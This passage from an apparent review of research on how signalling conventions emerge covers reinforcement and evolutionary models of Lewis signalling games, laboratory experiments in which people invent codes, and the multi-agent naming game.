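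Qⱼ(t) = φ₀ · Qⱼ(t − 1) + φ₁ · Xⱼ(t − 1)

Here X is what the player earned from option j last time, or zero if she chose another option. The number φ₀ is the share of the old weight that she keeps, so a player with φ₀ = 1 never forgets. The number φ₁ sets how much the latest reward counts. She chooses each option with a probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of the weights. A player can follow this rule without knowing what anyone else earned, or even that she is playing a game.

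The simplest version sets φ₀ and φ₁ to 1, starts every weight at 1, and counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, describe it with urns. The sexton has one urn for land and one for sea, each with a ball for one lantern and a ball for two. Revere has an urn for each number of lanterns, each with a ball for land and a ball for sea. Each man draws at random from the urn that matches what he has seen. Each then puts his ball back and, if the warning was right, adds another of the same kind. Modellers still use this version, and *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the same equal starting weights as a common choice.

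A success adds a ball for the same pairing of troops and lanterns to both men's urns, so four numbers describe everything the two have learned. Three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Troops | Lanterns | Revere warns of | Land–one | Land–two | Sea–one | Sea–two | Chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | land | one | land | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 51.4% |
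| 2 | sea | one | land | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 51.4% |
| 3 | sea | two | sea | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 55.6% |

In the first round both men choose at random with equal odds, and they succeed. The sexton is now twice as likely to hang one lantern as two when the troops go by land, and Revere is twice as likely to read one lantern as land. In the second round the troops go by sea. The sexton has no experience of this case and hangs one lantern. Revere gives the wrong warning, so the weights stay the same. In the third round the troops go by sea again, and the men succeed by chance with two lanterns. They now succeed if both follow the emerging code or both depart from it, which has a probability of (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 5/9.

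Progress is slow from here. Even if every success from the start fitted the same code, the pair would need 37 successes with land and 37 with sea before they could expect to be right 95% of the time. Usually some early successes fit the other code, and later successes have to outweigh them.

### Fitting the rule to people

Blume and colleagues fitted the general version to the senders' choices in 15 groups, three from each of five treatments, all with private symbols. They set every initial weight to 500 (a success in the basic game paid 700) and chose the values of φ₀ and φ₁ that best fit each group. On average the rule explained 79% of the variation in the messages senders chose.

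In 14 of the 15 groups, the data ruled out the version in which φ₀ and φ₁ are both 1. In the three groups that played the basic game with a record, φ₀ was between 0.38 and 0.51, so senders kept about half of an old weight or less. This forgetting makes habits form quickly. With the estimates for one of these groups, 0.38 and 0.65, three successes in a row raise the probability of a message from 50% to 96%, compared with 84% for a player who never forgets.

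Blume and colleagues compared this rule with a belief-based one, which has the same form but replaces the player's own reward with the average reward of everyone who made the same choice in that round. A sender therefore learns from the other five senders' rewards as well as her own. The belief-based rule explained 79.9% of the variation.

A formal test did not separate the two rules. It accepted both in five groups, rejected both in four, and favoured each in three. It favoured learning from one's own rewards in the three groups without a record, and two of the three groups where it favoured the belief-based rule had played the same game with a record. This pattern fits the idea that people use whatever information they have, but six groups are too few to establish it. Blume and colleagues call the result a "Scotch verdict", meaning that neither case is proved.

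The data were also an easy test for both rules, because behaviour typically settled within five to seven rounds, and after that almost any sensible rule predicts that people will carry on as before. When Blume and colleagues dropped the settled choices, the test still favoured neither rule. The belief-based rule is also a weak account of the senders, because the record did not show receivers' actions and senders could not have known what the others had earned.

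### Two equally likely states

A good fit over 20 periods doesn't show where the rule leads in the long run. Argiento and colleagues answered that question for the urns. Write A, B, C and D for the four weights in the order of the table. If the two states are equally likely, the chance of success is

½ + (AD − BC)² / [2(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)]

A square cannot be negative, so players who follow the rule never expect to do worse than chance. They do exactly as well as chance when AD equals BC, that is, when the sexton uses the two signals in the same proportions whatever he sees. If AD is larger, the pair leans towards one lantern for land, and if BC is larger, towards the opposite code.

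Argiento and colleagues proved that any lean toward one of the two codes tends to grow. Random draws keep pushing the players away from exact balance, so they can't stay there. The hardest part of the proof was showing that they also can't settle into a state where, for instance, one signal falls out of use. With probability 1, the share of successes approaches 100%, and the players are equally likely to settle on either code. Unequal starting weights change the odds between the codes, but the players still reach one of them.

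This answers Lewis's question for the smallest game. Two players who cannot reason about each other will arrive at a signalling system by repeating what worked. However, the theorem covers only the infinitely long run and does not establish how many rounds the players need.

Large populations need a different model. The usual one is the replicator dynamics, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978 to describe the process behind evolutionary stability. If a share xᵢ of the population uses strategy i, the share changes at the rate

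dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (πᵢ − π̄)

where πᵢ is the average payoff of strategy i against the present population and π̄ is the average payoff of everybody. Strategies that earn more than average spread, whether because their users have more offspring or because other people imitate them. In the town where everyone pools until a few adopt a code, the code spreads slowly at first, because its users seldom meet each other. It grows about 90 times as fast when a tenth of the town uses it as when a hundredth does.

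Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, applied this model to people who sometimes send and sometimes receive, which gives 16 strategies in the two-state game. He proved that if the states are equally likely, almost every starting mix of strategies leads to a signalling system. A mix chosen at random has zero probability of being an exception. One exception is a population split exactly in half between the two signalling systems, where both earn the same, but one extra user of either would tip the population towards it.

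### When one state is more likely

The philosopher Brian Skyrms wrote in 1996 that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty". As he explains in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, the result for equally likely states fits that view, but the result for unequally likely states does not.

Suppose the troops come by land nine times in ten. All riders warn of a land attack, half the sextons always hang one lantern, and the other half always hang two. A sexton who begins to use a code gains nothing, because no rider looks at the lanterns. A rider who begins to read the lanterns is right only half the time, against 90% for the other riders, because the lanterns are unrelated to the route and lead him to warn of a sea attack far too often. In the balanced game the first users of a code lost nothing by trying it, but here the rider who tries it does much worse, so the code never spreads.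 Some starting mixes therefore lead to signalling and others to pooling, and the share that leads to pooling rises as the states become more unequal. Simulations with urns suggest the same for reinforcement learning.

The pooling is not fully stable, because nothing keeps the sextons at an even split. If they all came to hang one lantern, a rider could begin to read two lanterns as the sea without losing anything. Josef Hofbauer and Huttegger studied what happens if a small fraction of people also change strategy at random. If senders and receivers do so at the same rate, almost every starting mix again leads to signalling as long as the likelier state has a probability below about 0.78. Above that, pooling can persist. If receivers change at random twice as often as senders, pooling is unstable however unequal the states' probabilities are.

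Skyrms mentions two other factors that favour signalling. People may meet others like themselves more often than they would by chance, which lets the few users of a code benefit from each other. The stakes may also be higher in rare states. The calculation gives a missed sea attack the same weight as a missed land attack, but an animal that overlooks a rare predator may be killed. A large enough difference in stakes can offset a difference in probability.

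### Three states

With three states, evolution can fail to produce perfect communication even if all three are equally likely. Suppose a town reaches a partial pooling equilibrium in which sextons hang no lantern whether the redcoats stay home or come by land. Some sextons signal a sea attack with one lantern and others with two, while some riders who see no lantern go home and others warn of a land attack.

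The town has more signals than it needs for one message and too few for others, but nobody can correct this alone. Riders take any lantern to mean the sea, and a rider who began to read two lanterns as land would give the wrong warning whenever he met a sexton who used them for the sea. A few newcomers with a perfect code would always understand each other but would do worse than the natives in most of their encounters.

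Pawlowitsch (2006), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*, showed which imperfect codes can persist when the states are equally likely. Two states may share a signal, as with homonyms, and one state may have two signals, as with synonyms. But a code cannot last if one signal is unused while one state goes unrecognized, because people could start using that signal for that state without communicating any less well. Nor can a code last if two states share the same two signals, because people could assign one signal to each state and still communicate just as well with everyone else.

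Partial pooling is possible but uncommon in the three-state game. In simulations by Kevin Zollman, 4.7% of starting points led to it and the rest led to signalling systems. Random changes of strategy make it rarer still. Huttegger points out that a population in a partial pooling equilibrium can drift along it, since many mixes of strategies do equally well, until it reaches a mix that users of a better code can invade. Simulated populations with a mutation rate of 1% or 0.1% always ended up near a signalling system. Skyrms nevertheless said "I was wrong" and withdrew his claim of moral certainty.

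Argiento and colleagues left open whether reinforcement learners could end in partial pooling with three states. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) extended the analysis to any number of states and signals and found that they can. In the limit, a state with more than one signal cannot share any of them with another state, but any pattern that follows this rule is possible. The partial pooling code for the lanterns follows it, because the sea has synonyms of its own while home and land share a different signal. Jeffrey Barrett's simulations suggest that the problem grows with the size of the game, since learners ended in partial pooling more often with four states than with three, and more often with eight than with four.

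Costly signals create another trap. Jäger (2008), in *Evolutionary stability conditions for signaling games with costly signals*, gives an example in which one state occurs 75% of the time and one of the two signals costs a tenth of what a success is worth. If more than nine in ten receivers would take the costly signal to mean the common state, no sender gains by using it for the rare one. Everyone then uses the free signal and succeeds 75% of the time. Some starting points lead to outcomes like this one, although receivers' reading of the unused signal can drift until that signal is worth sending.

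### Twelve players without a record

The theorems suggest that people without a public record should find a code easily in the two-state game when the states are equally likely, less reliably when one state is likelier, and usually, but not always, when there are three states. Bruner and colleagues tested these predictions with students at the University of California, Irvine.

They ran 20 sessions, each with six senders and six receivers. Each game lasted 60 rounds, with players paired at random in every round. After a round, players saw only what had happened in their own pair. The states were symbols such as "@" and "!", and the signals were different symbols, such as "#" and "%". The computer shuffled the order of the choices on the screen. The experimenters called the participants "role 1" and "role 2" instead of senders and receivers, but they did call the sender's choice a signal.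 They paid each player for two randomly chosen rounds of each game, $4 for a success and $1 for a failure. Players in the two-state games knew that one state might be more likely than the other but had to find out for themselves whether it was.

| Game | Groups | Result after 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely states | 4 | all close to a signalling system |
| One state has probability 0.7 | 8 | 7 close to a signalling system, 1 pooled |
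| One state has probability 0.9 | 8 | 4 reached a signalling system, 4 did not |
| Three equally likely states | 10 | 3 reached a signalling system, 7 did not |

In the balanced game, most players were following a common code by the 30th round. This is the best evidence that people can develop a common code without the population history. The 1998 groups without that history had only 20 periods, while these players had 60 and no practice session with letters. Few groups coordinated perfectly, because a player or two often held out. One sender kept sending the same signal in both states, although every receiver was following the code.

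When one state had a probability of 0.7, the seven successful groups were right about 90% of the time in the last ten rounds. In the eighth group, receivers always guessed the likelier state and senders chose signals without regard to the state, much as Skyrms describes.

The results at 0.9 agree with the prediction that pooling becomes more common, but the evidence is limited because a sender meets the rare state only about six times in 60 rounds. One of the four unsuccessful groups clearly pooled and two came close. Bruner and colleagues write that receivers in the fourth group would have done better to ignore the signals, but the choices they report for the last ten rounds suggest the opposite. Senders always used one signal in the common state and used the other only in the rare state, where they sent it a quarter of the time. Receivers who acted on these signals would be right 92.5%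 of the time, compared with 90% if they ignored them. It was the senders who could have done better, by using the second signal whenever the rare state occurred. Even this reading is uncertain, because the whole group saw that state only about six times in those ten rounds.

With three states, most groups did better than chance, and all ten did better in their last ten rounds than in their first ten. None settled on partial pooling. The seven unsuccessful groups seem to have still been learning when the game ended, so the experiment shows that three states are harder than two but does not show whether people get trapped in partial pooling.

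### Why people are faster than the model

To see how long learning should take, Bruner and colleagues simulated groups of 12 players who followed a simple reinforcement rule. The simulated players needed an average of 6,789 rounds to reach 95% of the best possible payoff in the balanced game, and 43,993 rounds with three states. The students were mostly using a code after about 30 rounds, less than a hundredth as many, though this is not quite the same standard as reaching 95% of the best payoff.

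The model also predicted the wrong order of difficulty. Simulated players had more trouble with unequally likely states than with three states, while the students found three states harder. Bruner and colleagues suggest that people who already use language are inclined to try signalling strategies. With two states there are few such strategies, so a group can quickly settle on the same one, but with three there are many more.

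Forgetting is probably part of the explanation too. The estimates from the 1998 data imply that people's habits become firm after a few successes, while in the simplest version of the rule old weights never fade. Still, the students already knew that a signal could inform someone, while the simulated players had to learn this. The theorem shows that reinforcement is enough to produce a code, and the experiment shows that people can produce one without a public record, but together they don't show that people do it by reinforcement alone.

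### Does a convention need common knowledge?

Lewis thought people keep to a convention because of what they have reason to expect of each other. Skyrms asked where the common knowledge behind these expectations comes from, since people may need some way of communicating before they can have it. Huttegger raised a similar doubt about salience. Lewis had suggested that someone could warn others of quicksand by putting a scarecrow in it up to the chest. Huttegger objected that passers-by must already see the scarecrow as representing a person in danger, which is itself a kind of meaning.

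In *Establishing conventional communication systems*, Barr (2004) used computer simulations to test whether a population can establish a shared code without common knowledge. The agents had four meanings and four forms, which can be paired one-to-one in 24 ways. In each round, every agent met one partner, and the two tried to communicate all four meanings. Agents learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and they kept no record of who their partners were or what other agents did.

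Some agents were simple neural networks that learned by reinforcement, and their populations always settled on one code. A population of 10,000 took 178 rounds on average to do so, only 86 more than a population of 100. In that time, no agent in the larger population could have met more than 2% of the others.

Other agents followed a rule called Stay–Switch, which let Barr control how much they remembered. An agent kept its code as long as the code worked. After a failure, it might swap the form that had failed with its least reliable one, and it was more likely to do so if the failed form had often failed before. Populations of 100 agreed fastest when each agent considered only the current and previous two interactions. With a memory longer than ten, they never agreed completely within the 10,000 rounds Barr allowed. Old successes reflect how others used to speak, so they can mislead an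 agent while the population is still changing.

Stay–Switch populations of 1,000 or more never agreed when agents met at random. When Barr placed 1,000 such agents on a map and let them talk mostly to their neighbours, 85% of the populations agreed if each agent had about nine regular partners, but only 44% did if each had 27. The neural networks did better with more partners. Populations that failed to agree usually divided into regional dialects, with neighbouring dialects resembling each other.

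These results show that a population can come to share a code without common knowledge, but not that it is likely to, partly because Barr's agents had an easier problem than the ones in the theorems. A Stay–Switch agent always holds one of the 24 complete codes, so it can't pool, and the population only has to choose among codes that work. The neural networks could hold imperfect codes, but their learning rule pushed them towards one form for each meaning. Barr also chose the networks' learning rates after a search in which only 28% of the settings led to agreement in even one of ten trials.

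An experiment with people also gives some support. Barr describes a 1994 study by Simon Garrod and Gwyneth Doherty in which players met a series of partners without being told that they all belonged to one group. Ways of describing things spread to nearly the whole group. But Barr admits that the players may have guessed they were in a community when partner after partner spoke alike.

Barr's agents have no conventions by Lewis's definition, since they expect nothing of each other. Huttegger drops the requirement of mutual expectations and counts a regularity as a convention if everyone follows it, it is a strict equilibrium, and the game has another strict equilibrium. The agents' codes meet this definition, and so would the signals of animals or cells.

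The two accounts differ about what a speaker will do with a stranger. Suppose you believe your community uses one word for something, but you have spent the day with someone who uses another. Lewis's speaker returns to the community's word with the next person, while Barr's agents go on using whichever word worked last. The senders in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's tangram experiment behaved more like Lewis's speaker, dropping their short labels when a new receiver arrived. Barr accepts that people have and use such knowledge about their communities, but suggests they may get it by noticing shared practices that have already formed.

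## Codes that people invent in the laboratory, from 2005

The players in Blume's experiments only had to settle what ready-made symbols meant. The first speakers of a language also had to make the signs and find ways of combining them, because no language has a separate word for everything its speakers might want to describe.

Around 2005, experimenters began studying the codes people build when given raw material, such as a drawing pad or a few letters with prices attached, instead of finished symbols. Galantucci, Garrod and Roberts (2012) call this research experimental semiotics, after semiotics, the study of signs. Most players share a goal, as the sexton and Revere do, and most keep the same partner throughout.

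### Four rooms and a fading line

Galantucci (2005), in *An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems*, had pairs of people in separate places play a video game. Each player moved an agent around four connected rooms arranged two by two. Each room had a different icon on its floor (a triangle, a hexagon, a flower or a circle), and players saw only the room their own agent was in. The agents started each round in different rooms, and the pair won if both were in the same room after at most one move each. Players who guessed would win half the time. A win earned two points and a loss took away four, so guessing lost points on average. A pair started with 50 points and had to reach 100.

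The players could communicate only by drawing with a stylus on a small pad, and Galantucci had set up the pad so that they couldn't write. The trace faded quickly and slid down the screen at a constant speed whatever the hand did, as on a seismograph. Only sideways movements registered, so a circle came out as a wavy line.

Nine of the ten pairs reached 100 points within three hours, taking 76 minutes on average. One of the nine needed repeated help from the experimenter, because one player thought the game was pure luck and ignored the pad for most of the first hour. The pair that failed had signs, but one player used the same mark for the room the agent was in and the room it was about to enter, and ignored the partner's many attempts to settle its meaning. Galantucci stopped them after more than 160 minutes, with the score near zero.

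Eight of the successful pairs then played for five minutes without the pad and five minutes with it. On average they lost 16.5 points without it and gained 22.5 with it.

The nine pairs used three kinds of code. Three pairs numbered the rooms and drew as many strokes as the room's number. Four based their signs on the rooms' icons. One of these pairs drew three dashes for the triangle, six for the hexagon, five for the flower and one for the circle. The other two pairs drew a vertical line on the left or right of the panel for a room on the left or right of the map. This did not distinguish upper rooms from lower ones, but a player on the left who saw a line on the left knew that the partner must be in the other left-hand room, since the two never started in the same room.

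Early in the game, four pairs stopped playing and toured the rooms together, drawing a sign in each. They took an average of 32 minutes to reach 100 points, while the other five successful pairs, who learned the signs by trial and error, took an average of 111 minutes. On a tour both players can see the room, so the sign can hardly mean anything else. The tour served the same purpose as the meeting at which the sexton and Revere agreed on their code, but without words. However, the pairs chose their own methods, so the faster ones may simply have been better at the game.

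These signs were less arbitrary than Blume's asterisk. Five dashes suit a flower with five petals, and a line on the left suits a room on the left, so partners could use such resemblances as focal points. Galantucci's pad prevented players from writing letters or drawing pictures, but they could still use number and direction. His results are good evidence that people quickly find a code when signs can resemble what they stand for, but weak evidence about how they would manage without such resemblances.

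Eight pairs went on to games with nine and then 16 rooms. Two of them had numbered the original four rooms in almost the same way. One pair kept counting and ended up drawing as many as 16 lines for a room, although both players could see that this was impractical. The other pair began to build signs from parts. A vertical stroke came to mean "below", so a vertical stroke followed by the three lines for the circle room meant the room below the circle room. Two vertical strokes meant two rooms down, and a long horizontal stroke meant "over to the right". This code is compositional, meaning that the parts of a message stand for parts of what it describes. The pair that invented it finished the 16-room game in 45 minutes, while the pair that counted took 102.

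Having many signs was not enough to win, however. One pair had signs for 14 of the 16 rooms and was still near zero after 150 minutes. Another had signs for only seven but finished in 62 minutes, because the two players had worked out how to split up the search without signalling.

### Drawings that only partners understand

In *Foundations of representation* (2007), Simon Garrod and his colleagues let people draw normally in a task that resembled Pictionary. The sender drew the items on a list one by one, and the receiver, who had the same items, worked out which one each drawing meant. The list contained places, people, kinds of film, objects and abstract words, many of them easy to confuse. Neither player was allowed to speak or use letters. They went through the items six times, swapping roles after each round.

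When the receiver could respond, the drawings became simpler and looked less like the things they stood for. Repetition alone did not have this effect, just as people speaking into a tape recorder shortened their descriptions less than people with a listener. In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Understanding Interactive Graphical Communication*, Fay, Garrod and colleagues found that how much partners refined their drawings depended on how much they could interact, which ranged from standing side by side at a whiteboard to no interaction.

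If a player draws a theatre with a stage, curtains and rows of seats, and the partner recognizes it, the player can draw just two curtains next time, because they only have to remind the partner of the earlier picture. Somebody who never saw that picture sees two wavy lines. Garrod and his colleagues found that people who had taken no part in the exchange were worse at identifying the drawings.

Partners help each other by copying each other's signs and by showing whether they have understood. Fay and colleagues (2018), in *How to Create Shared Symbols*, separated the two and found that copying mainly improved understanding, while feedback mainly made the signs quicker to produce.

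The drawing experiments suggest that partners can start a code without a lucky guess, a possibility that Lewis's game leaves out. A drawing can succeed the first time because it looks like its object, and by the time it no longer does, the partners have already succeeded several times. This works only for things that people can draw or mime, but the items in the experiments included some abstract words.

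### Letters that cost money

Selten and Warglien (2007), in *The emergence of simple languages in an experimental coordination game*, gave people letters to combine instead of letting them draw. The 152 participants in Trento, Italy, played in anonymous pairs, usually for 60 periods with the same partner. Both players saw the same geometrical figures, which differed in shape, in the mark inside them (such as a dot or a cross) and sometimes in colour.

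In every period, both players wrote down a complete code, giving each figure a string of permitted letters. The computer then chose one player as the sender and picked one of the figures. If both players had written the same string for that figure, each earned 10 talers, at two euro cents per taler. The sender paid 2 or 3 talers for each letter, whether or not the message succeeded. After a failure, the receiver learned which figure the sender had meant, and the sender learned the receiver's string for it. Both could then revise their codes.

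The receiver's task is stricter here than in Lewis's game. If one player wrote RM for a figure and the other wrote MR, the message failed, although someone who received MR might well have understood it.

The first session began with two letters, R and S. In the main version, M and Z became available after ten periods and V and F after 30, as new figures appeared. Some participants stayed for a second session with a new partner, which makes 113 cases in all:

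| In the last period | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No common code | 66 | 58% |
| Common code without a grammar | 32 | 28% |
| Common code with a regular pattern that was not compositional | 1 | 1% |
| Common compositional code | 14 | 12% |

Forty-two percent of the pairs reached a common code. A pair counted as having one only if the partners' codes agreed on every figure the computer had chosen for them during the game, so some of the other 58% probably understood each other much of the time.

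Pairs earned more when one player did most of the revising. Suppose one player calls a circle R and the other calls it S. If both adopt the other's letter after a failure, they fail again with the letters reversed, but if only one switches, they succeed. The problem resembles Battle of the Sexes, where pairs did best when only one player could speak. The rules did not assign a leader, so pairs had to develop these roles on their own. This evidence is a correlation, and a pair that found a code easily would also have had less to revise.

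Pairs also reached a common code less often when they had fewer letters. In a version with two letters for the first 30 periods and three after that, 5 of 19 pairs did so, compared with 28 of 57 in the main version, though the difference is not significant at the 5% level. No pair used a compositional code with the two-letter set, although one was logically possible. Pairs could have written RR for a circle with a dot and RS for a circle with a cross, but then R would mean "circle" in first place and "dot" in second. Selten and Warglien point out that people find such systems hard to invent, and that numerals whose value depends on their position came late in history.

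### Why new figures favour compositional codes

Take six figures, a circle and a triangle that can each be plain or contain a dot or a cross. The table gives two codes like those in the experiment, with the price of each message in talers:

| Figure | Compositional code | Price | Arbitrary code | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle | R | 2 | R | 2 |
| circle with dot | RM | 5 | M | 3 |
| circle with cross | RZ | 5 | SS | 4 |
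| triangle | S | 2 | S | 2 |
| triangle with dot | SM | 5 | RZ | 5 |
| triangle with cross | SZ | 5 | Z | 3 |
| average | | 4.0 | | 3.2 |

The arbitrary code is cheaper because it gives single letters to four of the six figures. If the same figures keep recurring, the players can memorize it and save a little on every message. Selten and Warglien found that under these conditions grammars brought no particular advantage and efficient arbitrary codes often did better.

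If a square and a star are added, a pair with the compositional code can agree to call them V and F. The players can then write VF for a square with a star, RF for a circle with a star and VM for a square with a dot, and both will write the same strings without having used them before. A pair with the arbitrary code has to agree on a string for each new figure separately. A failed message costs the two players 20 talers in total, as much as the cheaper code saves in about 24 messages.

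The records of individual pairs support this. Five pairs had a common compositional code when V and F arrived, and all five extended it to the new figures. Five others had codes with some other regular pattern, and none of these codes survived.

In one version, Selten and Warglien made novelty the main problem. In the second session, pairs first became familiar with the shapes, inserts and colours, then had to communicate 36 new combinations of all three, each only once. Learning from failure was useless because no figure returned. Five of the 17 pairs developed a common compositional code, and each earned more than any of the other 12. These five averaged 635 talers, against 211 for the rest.

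Experience alone does not explain the grammars. Only one of nine independent groups that played a second session with the same rules as the first produced a grammar, compared with four of six groups that faced new figures. The five successful pairs may have been the most able, so the gap in earnings probably exaggerates how much the grammar helped. Still, it is hard to see how a pair could have done well without one.

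Even so, most pairs did not develop a grammar, although the instructions had told them to expect new figures and they all spoke a language that combines words in this way. Two people who need a compositional code may therefore fail to agree on one within an hour.

### Silence for the common case

An efficient code should also use its shortest messages for the things people mention most. Under a related principle that linguists call Horn's rule, after Laurence Horn, ordinary expressions get ordinary meanings, and unusual or longer expressions get unusual ones. If someone says that a man gets mugged in New York every ten minutes, we take it to mean a different man each time. A speaker who meant the same man would have to say more.

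The figures in Selten and Warglien's experiment all occurred equally often, so it could not test this. De Jaegher, Rosenkranz and Weitzel (2008), in *Economic Laboratory Experiment on Horn's rule*, tested it with 114 people in Utrecht. One state occurred three times in four and the other once in four. The sender had only one signal, which cost 2 points to send, and could stay silent for free. In the basic game, both players gained 4 points if the receiver guessed the state correctly and lost 11 if not.

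Using the signal for the rare state costs the sender half a point per round on average, while using it for the common state costs a point and a half. Both arrangements are equilibria. Even in the more expensive one, once the receiver takes silence to mean the rare state, a sender in the common state does better to pay for the signal and end up with 2 points than to stay silent and lose 11. As in Lewis's game, there are two working codes, but here the first is better for the pair.

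De Jaegher and colleagues wanted to know why people would choose the more efficient code. Its efficiency might make it a focal point, or it might grow out of what receivers do before they have any signals. To separate the two explanations, they designed a second game in which guessing the rare state always earned 1 point, so an uninformed receiver did best to guess it. Animals that rarely meet a predator face a similar problem if a mistake is fatal. Without information they hide, so their signal might begin as an "all clear", which they would have to give most of the time.

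With a costly signal, pairs followed Horn's rule in both games, so efficiency mattered more than the starting point. Sessions played with such a signal 12 times, and each time the two players acted in line with the rule in 59% to 91% of rounds.

When the signal was free, neither code was more efficient, and participants followed the precedent of earlier rounds in which they had guessed the state by themselves. Those rounds gave silence a meaning. In one session, ten rounds of a guessing game favoured guessing the common state, and participants later used the signal for the rare state in 69% of rounds with a partner. In another session the guessing game favoured the rare state, and pairs used the signal for the common state in 70% of rounds. Both groups mostly kept to their code later, with new partners and different payoffs. These are single sessions, but *Economic Principles in Communication*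 (2014), the later version of the study, also concludes that focal points best explain the results with costly signals and that evolutionary theory best explains the results with free ones.

### A code passed down a chain

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested whether a language could acquire structure without anybody designing it. Their participants were only trying to remember a language, whereas the players in all the experiments above were trying to be understood.

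Each participant learned an "alien" language of written labels for 27 pictures. Each picture showed one of three shapes in one of three colours, moving in one of three ways. The first participant's labels were random strings of syllables. Participants studied the labels for about half of the pictures and then labelled all 27. The next person learned from about half of those answers, and so on for ten people. Nobody knew that the labels came from another participant, and many did not notice that the test included pictures they had not studied.

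Kirby and colleagues ran four such chains. By the end, people copied the language far more accurately, sometimes perfectly, including labels they had never seen. They could do this partly because the languages had shrunk from 27 words to between two and five. The remaining words followed a pattern. In one chain, "tuge" came to mean anything that moved horizontally and "poi" anything that moved in a spiral, while bouncing objects had a different word for each shape.

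The labels changed because each person studied only half of them. A label used for just one picture has about an even chance of being among those the next person studies, so it has roughly one chance in 1,000 of getting through ten people in a row. If all nine spiralling pictures are called "poi", the next person will almost certainly study at least one of them, because the chance of missing all nine is below one in 2,000. People fill the gaps with patterns they have noticed, and their answers make those patterns stronger for the next learner.

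A language with two words is easy to learn but not very useful, so Kirby and colleagues changed the training in a second experiment. If a word had come to stand for several pictures, the next person studied it with only one of them, which kept ambiguous words from spreading. The four chains ended with 12 to 23 words, and copying still became more accurate. In one chain, the words had developed separate parts for colour, shape and movement, except for one irregular word, "renana", for a bouncing red circle.

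The difference in the number of words is large, but each condition had only four chains. Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, re-analysed the data and estimated the gap in the tenth generation at 0.45 words per picture, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.74. The filter therefore almost certainly kept more words in the languages, though how many more is uncertain.

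### Partners, newcomers and structure

The codes differ largely because their users faced different difficulties:

| Experiment | What people were trying to do | Main difficulty | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings with a partner | be understood | the effort of drawing the same items again | simpler, more arbitrary signs |
| Letters, returning figures | be understood cheaply | the price of letters | arbitrary strings, if any code |
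| Letters, new figures | be understood cheaply | figures that never return | compositional codes in 5 of 17 pairs |
| Chains | copy a language | half of the labels missing | a few broad words |
| Chains with the filter | copy a language | missing labels, no ambiguous words | more words, sometimes with parts |

The filter is an artificial substitute for the need to be understood, since parents don't remove ambiguous words from what their children hear. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* describes a later experiment that replaced the filter with real communication between pairs of people. The results depended on whether new people had to learn the language. When the same two people stayed throughout, the random labels hardly changed, because the labels already distinguished every picture and the pair had no reason to replace them. The review concludes that compositional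 codes need both learning, which keeps the language simple, and communication, which keeps it expressive.

Selten and Warglien's results support this only in part. Their pairs had no new learners, yet some developed compositional codes when new figures kept arriving. With either new learners or new figures, people have to label things they have learned no label for, which never happens to a pair that keeps talking about the same few things. This need seems a better explanation than learning itself, and it also accounts for Galantucci's pair who invented a stroke for "below" when the map grew.

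Copying does not replace interaction either. *Can iterated learning explain the emergence of graphical symbols?* (2012) reports that when researchers turned the drawing task into a chain of learners, the drawings did not become steadily simpler and more symbolic, whereas between partners they do. A person who copies a drawing probably can't tell which strokes a partner doesn't need.

Most of these codes are shared by only two people. *When three's a crowd*, a study of codes in groups of three, stresses that extending a pair's code to a larger group is not straightforward, which agrees with what Weber and Camerer found when they merged pairs. De Jaegher's sessions and Kirby's chains come closer to a convention in a community, since their codes passed to people who had not helped to create them.

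Like Blume's players, the participants already had a language, so they may have reproduced its structure instead of discovering it. Two later lines of work reduce this worry but don't remove it. In one, Bohn, Kachel and Tomasello (2019) object that earlier experiments do not explain how a language-like system can grow out of signals that people make up on the spot. They had children convey meanings to a partner over a video call with the sound off, and the children created a new communication system. These children also had a language already, though they had less practice with it than adults.

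The other study, by Kean and colleagues, involved two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. As Capone describes it, the two saw examples of a hidden rule that turned one list of numbers into another. They worked out the rule as well as healthy people did and conveyed it to someone else by gesture or drawing. So people can invent signals for something as abstract as a rule without relying much on language, though these two had used language for years before their illness.

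## Artificial agents in the same games, from 1995

People who take part in laboratory experiments already have a language, but researchers who use programs as players can decide what the players start with. In the 1990s computer scientists began to build populations of agents that started with no words. The most recent programs, language models, start with a great deal of language because companies train them on vast amounts of human writing.

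### How a population settles on one word

The computer scientist Luc Steels introduced the naming game in 1995. *Diversity, competition, extinction* (2010) describes an original version with agents that could see the objects around them, make up random names for them and send the names to each other. The agents earned a payoff whenever both used the same word for an object. Van Eecke and Beuls (2020), in *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, stress that in such games only the two agents in a conversation learn from it and nothing controls the group from outside.

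A group that included Steels later reduced the game to its simplest form. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, take a population of N agents, each with an empty list of words, and a single object to name. In every game the computer picks a speaker and a hearer at random, and they follow these rules:

1. The speaker picks a word from its list at random, or invents one if the list is empty.
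2. If the hearer does not have the word, the game fails and the hearer adds the word to its list.
3. If the hearer has the word, the game succeeds and both agents delete every other word they have.

A run with four agents, A to D, might go like this:

| Game | Speaker to hearer | Word | Result | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | wabu (new) | failure | wabu | wabu | | |
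| 2 | C to D | tiko (new) | failure | wabu | wabu | tiko | tiko |
| 3 | B to C | wabu | failure | wabu | wabu | tiko, wabu | tiko |
| 4 | C to A | tiko | failure | wabu, tiko | wabu | tiko, wabu | tiko |
| 5 | C to D | tiko | success | wabu, tiko | wabu | tiko | tiko |
| 6 | D to A | tiko | success | tiko | wabu | tiko | tiko |
| 7 | A to B | tiko | failure | tiko | wabu, tiko | tiko | tiko |
| 8 | C to B | tiko | success | tiko | tiko | tiko | tiko |

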